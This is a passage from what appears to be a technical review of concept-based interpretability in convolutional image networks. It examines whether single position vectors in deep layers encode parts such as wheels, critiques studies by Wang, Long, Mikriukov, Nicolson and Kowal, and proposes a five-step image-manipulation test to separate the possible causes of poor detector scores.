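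But, as with any average over the grid, the score doesn't depend on which channels were active at the same position, so the toy layer's wheel adds as much to the score as a window and some road at different positions. Training therefore doesn't reward the last layer for keeping a concept's channels together or near the object. This threatens the sufficiency claim, because the evidence for a class can be divided among positions. It also affects a strict reading of the joint claim, because two channels don't have to be active at the same position to produce the same score.

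Nicolson and colleagues point out that, by this formula, a step along a concept vector changes the class score by the same amount in every image when no nonlinear operation follows the last convolutional layer. Their measure, the share of images in which the score rises, can then only be 0 or 1 for a given vector, so they left this layer out.

These arguments apply only to the last layer. In earlier layers, the network computes nonlinear functions of several channels at the same position, so it can matter whether those channels are active together. The arguments also don't apply to VGG-16, which has separate weights for each position of pool5.

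*Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* found that averaging over the grid doesn't necessarily remove location information either, because which channels are active can still encode location. This would explain why concepts on the left and on the right had different effects on the output of a ResNet-50 that Nicolson and colleagues trained on classes that depend on location. In such a network, the position vectors in late layers carry location because the classifier receives only their average.

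One could test how far a network depends on channels being active together by shuffling an intermediate layer in two ways. The first, which Agrawal and colleagues used, moves whole position vectors. The second moves each channel separately, which breaks up the joint patterns. If accuracy falls further under the second shuffle, the later layers rely on those patterns. Both shuffles produce activations unlike those of any real image, so the difference between the two results would be more informative than either result alone.

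### Do detectors get worse with depth?

If large patches ruined the code for parts, detectors built from deeper layers should perform worse. Wang and colleagues compared their clusters for cars at pool4 and pool5:

| Keypoint | Average precision at pool4 | Average precision at pool5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Windscreen | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Rear window | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Headlight | 0.41 | 0.55 |
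| Rear light | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Front | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Side | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Mean | 0.45 | 0.47 |

The means for pool4 and pool5 are almost equal. Wang and colleagues explain the differences between parts by size, saying that pool5 is better suited to big parts and pool4 to small ones. This fits windscreens and sides, which improved with pool5, and wheels and rear lights, which got worse. It doesn't fit headlights, which are small but improved the most.

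The merging of clusters could also explain the headlights result. At pool4, the headlights scored 0.53 before merging and 0.41 after. If the pool5 clusters were merged the same way, some of the differences between the layers may only reflect which clusters were merged. The unmerged pool4 clusters had a mean of 0.48, higher than either value in the table. The comparison therefore counts against a general collapse at pool5, but it doesn't show that either layer is better overall.

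The scores are surprising because the clusters looked less coherent at pool5. Wang and colleagues suspect that one reason is the difference between the theoretical and the effective receptive field. Someone judging a cluster sees patches 212 pixels wide, which may all have a windscreen in the middle but different streets around it. If the units respond mainly to the middle, the cluster can detect windscreens well even though its patches look dissimilar as a whole. Zhou and colleagues found that the effective field in AlexNet's pool5 was 37% as wide as the theoretical one. The same ratio in VGG-16 would give an effective field 78 pixels wide, a plausible width for a windscreen in these crops.

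To check this idea, Wang and colleagues used deconvolution to trace the activations back to the pixels and kept only the region with strong responses. The patches looked more alike within that region. But smaller pieces of any patch contain less that can differ, so a fair control would show equally small pieces from elsewhere in the same patches. The effective field can explain why the clusters look worse than they perform, but the study doesn't show it is the main reason.

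Long and colleagues provide stronger evidence that depth alone doesn't erase local information. They rebuilt images from patches with similar position vectors and compared the results with a control, in which each patch came from a random place within a conv3-sized neighbourhood. The control shows roughly what the reconstructions would look like if the vectors contained no information about where things are within their receptive fields. The real reconstructions kept eyes and tyres in place much better. In deeper layers, the replacement patches were less exact but still matched the originals in meaning, so a cat's eye might be replaced by an eye of another colour.

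In another experiment, they moved keypoint classifiers across images one pixel at a time, within a 21 × 21 pixel square around the true location. For a cat's left eye and nose, the strongest responses were close to the true location, often closer than the 16-pixel spacing of the grid. The researchers excluded any strongest response that fell on the border of the square, which makes the results look somewhat more precise than they are.

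They also matched conv4 vectors between different objects of the same class, penalizing matches that moved neighbouring points apart, and used the matches to transfer keypoints from one object to the other. A transferred keypoint counted as correct if it was within 10% of the object's size from the true one. Conv4 matching placed 24.9% of keypoints correctly, compared with 24.7% for SIFT and 19.9% for simply copying the coordinates. At a tolerance of 2.5%, the figures were 4.08%, 3.55% and 2.35%. The conv4 vectors were therefore about as precise as SIFT's hand-designed features, even though each vector was computed from a patch 131 pixels wide. But these experiments stop at the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet, so they can't show what happens in the last layers of a ResNet.

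Mikriukov and colleagues computed LoCEs in deeper and newer networks. They grouped the LoCEs of different concepts and measured purity, the share of LoCEs that belong to the most common concept in their group. In EfficientNet, purity on MS COCO rose from 0.27 in a middle layer to 0.37 in a deeper one and 0.47 in the last one they tested. On PASCAL VOC, a simpler dataset, it rose from 0.28 to 0.60. The increase was smaller in MobileNetV3 (0.26 to 0.30 on MS COCO), and in YOLOv5 purity peaked at 0.43 before falling to 0.31. Whole-object concepts therefore became easier to separate with depth in the two classifiers, EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, but this may not hold for parts such as wheels.

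How well a LoCE marks the object in its own image is much less informative in late layers. At the standard input size, EfficientNet's last tested layer has 320 channels but only 49 positions. With more weights than positions, a LoCE can reproduce almost any outline that fits the grid, even a meaningless one. The linear model's simplicity can't prevent overfitting where the weights outnumber the positions this clearly, contrary to what Mikriukov and colleagues argue.

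Direct comparisons between combinations of channels and single channels give mixed evidence for joint encoding. In *Net2Vec*'s segmentation task, combinations matched or beat the best single channel for fewer concepts in deeper layers, but in experiments by Colin and colleagues, their advantage grew with depth. The two studies used different networks and tasks, but neither found that the advantage disappeared in the deepest layers.

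### Telling the causes apart

A poor score in a deep layer doesn't reveal which of the four problems caused it. A series of changes to the image can. Start with a linear detector for one concept, such as "wheel", trained on single position vectors, and a set of new images with outlined wheels. Measure the effective field on those images and note the cut-off. Then:

1. **Change the surroundings.** Keep the pixels inside the effective patch and replace those outside it with pixels from other photographs.
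2. **Crop to the patch.** Blank out everything outside the effective patch.
3. **Move the wheel.** Shift it by a whole number of grid steps and read the vector at its new position.
4. **Add a second object.** Place a tree inside the patch without covering the wheel, and run detectors for both.
5. **Read the neighbours.** Train a second detector on 3 × 3 blocks of position vectors and compare the two on new images.

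| Step | Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Score holds | The code for the wheel doesn't depend on context |
| 1 | Score falls | The vector also carries context, which counts against the one-concept claim |
| 2 | Score holds | The effective patch contains enough evidence for the detector |
| 2 | Score falls, but held in step 1 | The blank area or its edges disturb the network |
| 3 | Score changes | The vector carries location, or padding affects it |
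| 4 | Both scores hold | Both joint codes work, and the one-concept claim is false for this patch |
| 4 | Only one score holds | One concept dominates the patch |
| 4 | Both scores fall | The two codes interfere with each other |
| 5 | Nine vectors do no better | One vector is enough for this concept |
| 5 | Nine vectors do better | One vector misses something, which may count against the sufficiency claim |

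Replacing the surroundings creates a visible seam, so a useful control is to paste the original patch into a slightly different photograph of the same scene. If the score falls just as much, the seam caused the drop. Synthetic images suit step 3 better because moving a wheel in a photograph leaves a hole. Changes outside the theoretical field shouldn't affect the vector unless the network contains blocks that average over the whole grid, so making such changes tests the software.

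In step 5, a detector that reads all nine vectors could do better than one that reads a single vector even if each vector contains the full code. If each vector also contains some independent noise, averaging nine of them reduces the noise to a third. A third detector can test for this by applying the same channel weights at all nine positions. If it does as well as the full 3 × 3 detector, the neighbours mostly repeat the same information. If the full detector is clearly better, the concept depends on how the pieces are arranged, which is strong evidence against the sufficiency claim.

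The five steps test the joint claim only if the best single channel goes through them too. If the combination beats that channel on ordinary photographs but loses its lead when the surroundings change, its advantage came from context rather than a better code for wheels.

Earlier studies have used parts of this procedure. Nicolson and colleagues moved concepts and greyed out regions, Kowal and colleagues blanked out everything around a segment, and Long and colleagues used one vector for one task and nine for another. The proposed additions are to replace the surroundings, add the second object, use the third detector, and apply all the steps to the same detector.

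### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to use an earlier layer, where patches include less of what surrounds the part. But Wang and colleagues got worse results at pool3, which they attributed to patches being too small to hold an entire part. Windscreens scored higher at pool5 and wheels at pool4, so it makes sense to choose the layer separately for each concept, using images that aren't used in the final test.

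A finding about wheels at pool4 may not hold at pool5. Nicolson and colleagues prove that a step along a concept vector in one layer can have the same effect as a fixed step in a later layer, for every input, only if the layers between them compute a linear function plus a periodic one. Layers with ReLU generally don't. They also checked whether concepts raise or lower class scores consistently across layers of ResNet-50. For 14% of concept-class pairs, the direction of the effect in at least a quarter of the layers differed from that in the rest.

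Kowal and colleagues instead work with segments of the image rather than positions. They divide each image into segments using the activations of the last layer, then divide those segments further using the layer before it, and so on. For each segment, they blank out the rest of the image, enlarge the segment to the input size, run it through the network, and average the activations over the grid. This removes the surroundings, but the blank areas create edges that don't occur in photographs, and averaging discards information about which channels were active at the same position. The full analysis of one class on a single graphics processor takes about 15 minutes for four layers and 36 hours for all layers.

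They report that their segments grow with the receptive field, from 3.5% of the image in an early layer of VGG-16 to 46.8% in a late one. But the method guarantees this growth, because every early segment is a piece of a later one. In ResNet-50, the segments cover 47.9%, 23.9%, 11.9% and 4.2% of the image, from the last layer backwards, which is close to what repeated halving would produce. In MViT, a transformer, they cover 50.1%, 28.1%, 15.2% and 7.5%, although the theoretical receptive field is the whole image in all four layers. The sizes are therefore weak evidence that the segments match what the units respond to.

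Kowal and colleagues also subtracted the average activation vectors of their concepts inside the network. This lowered accuracy across 50 classes faster than subtracting random directions did. Random directions are a weak control, because an average of real activations is large in channels that are usually active, whatever the concept. Averages from unrelated images would be a better comparison.

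A code can also span several positions. The concept vectors of Nicolson and colleagues cover the whole grid, so they can represent a wheel that exists only as an arrangement of arcs. But in the last layers of ResNet-50 they need 49 times as many weights as a vector with one weight per channel. Individual vectors for "striped" relied on different positions depending on the comparison images, and the pattern evened out across positions only after averaging many vectors. A detector for 3 × 3 blocks that uses the same weights across the image needs only nine weights per channel and can find the same arrangement anywhere. But using it tests a different hypothesis, because the neurons it combines do not share one receptive field.
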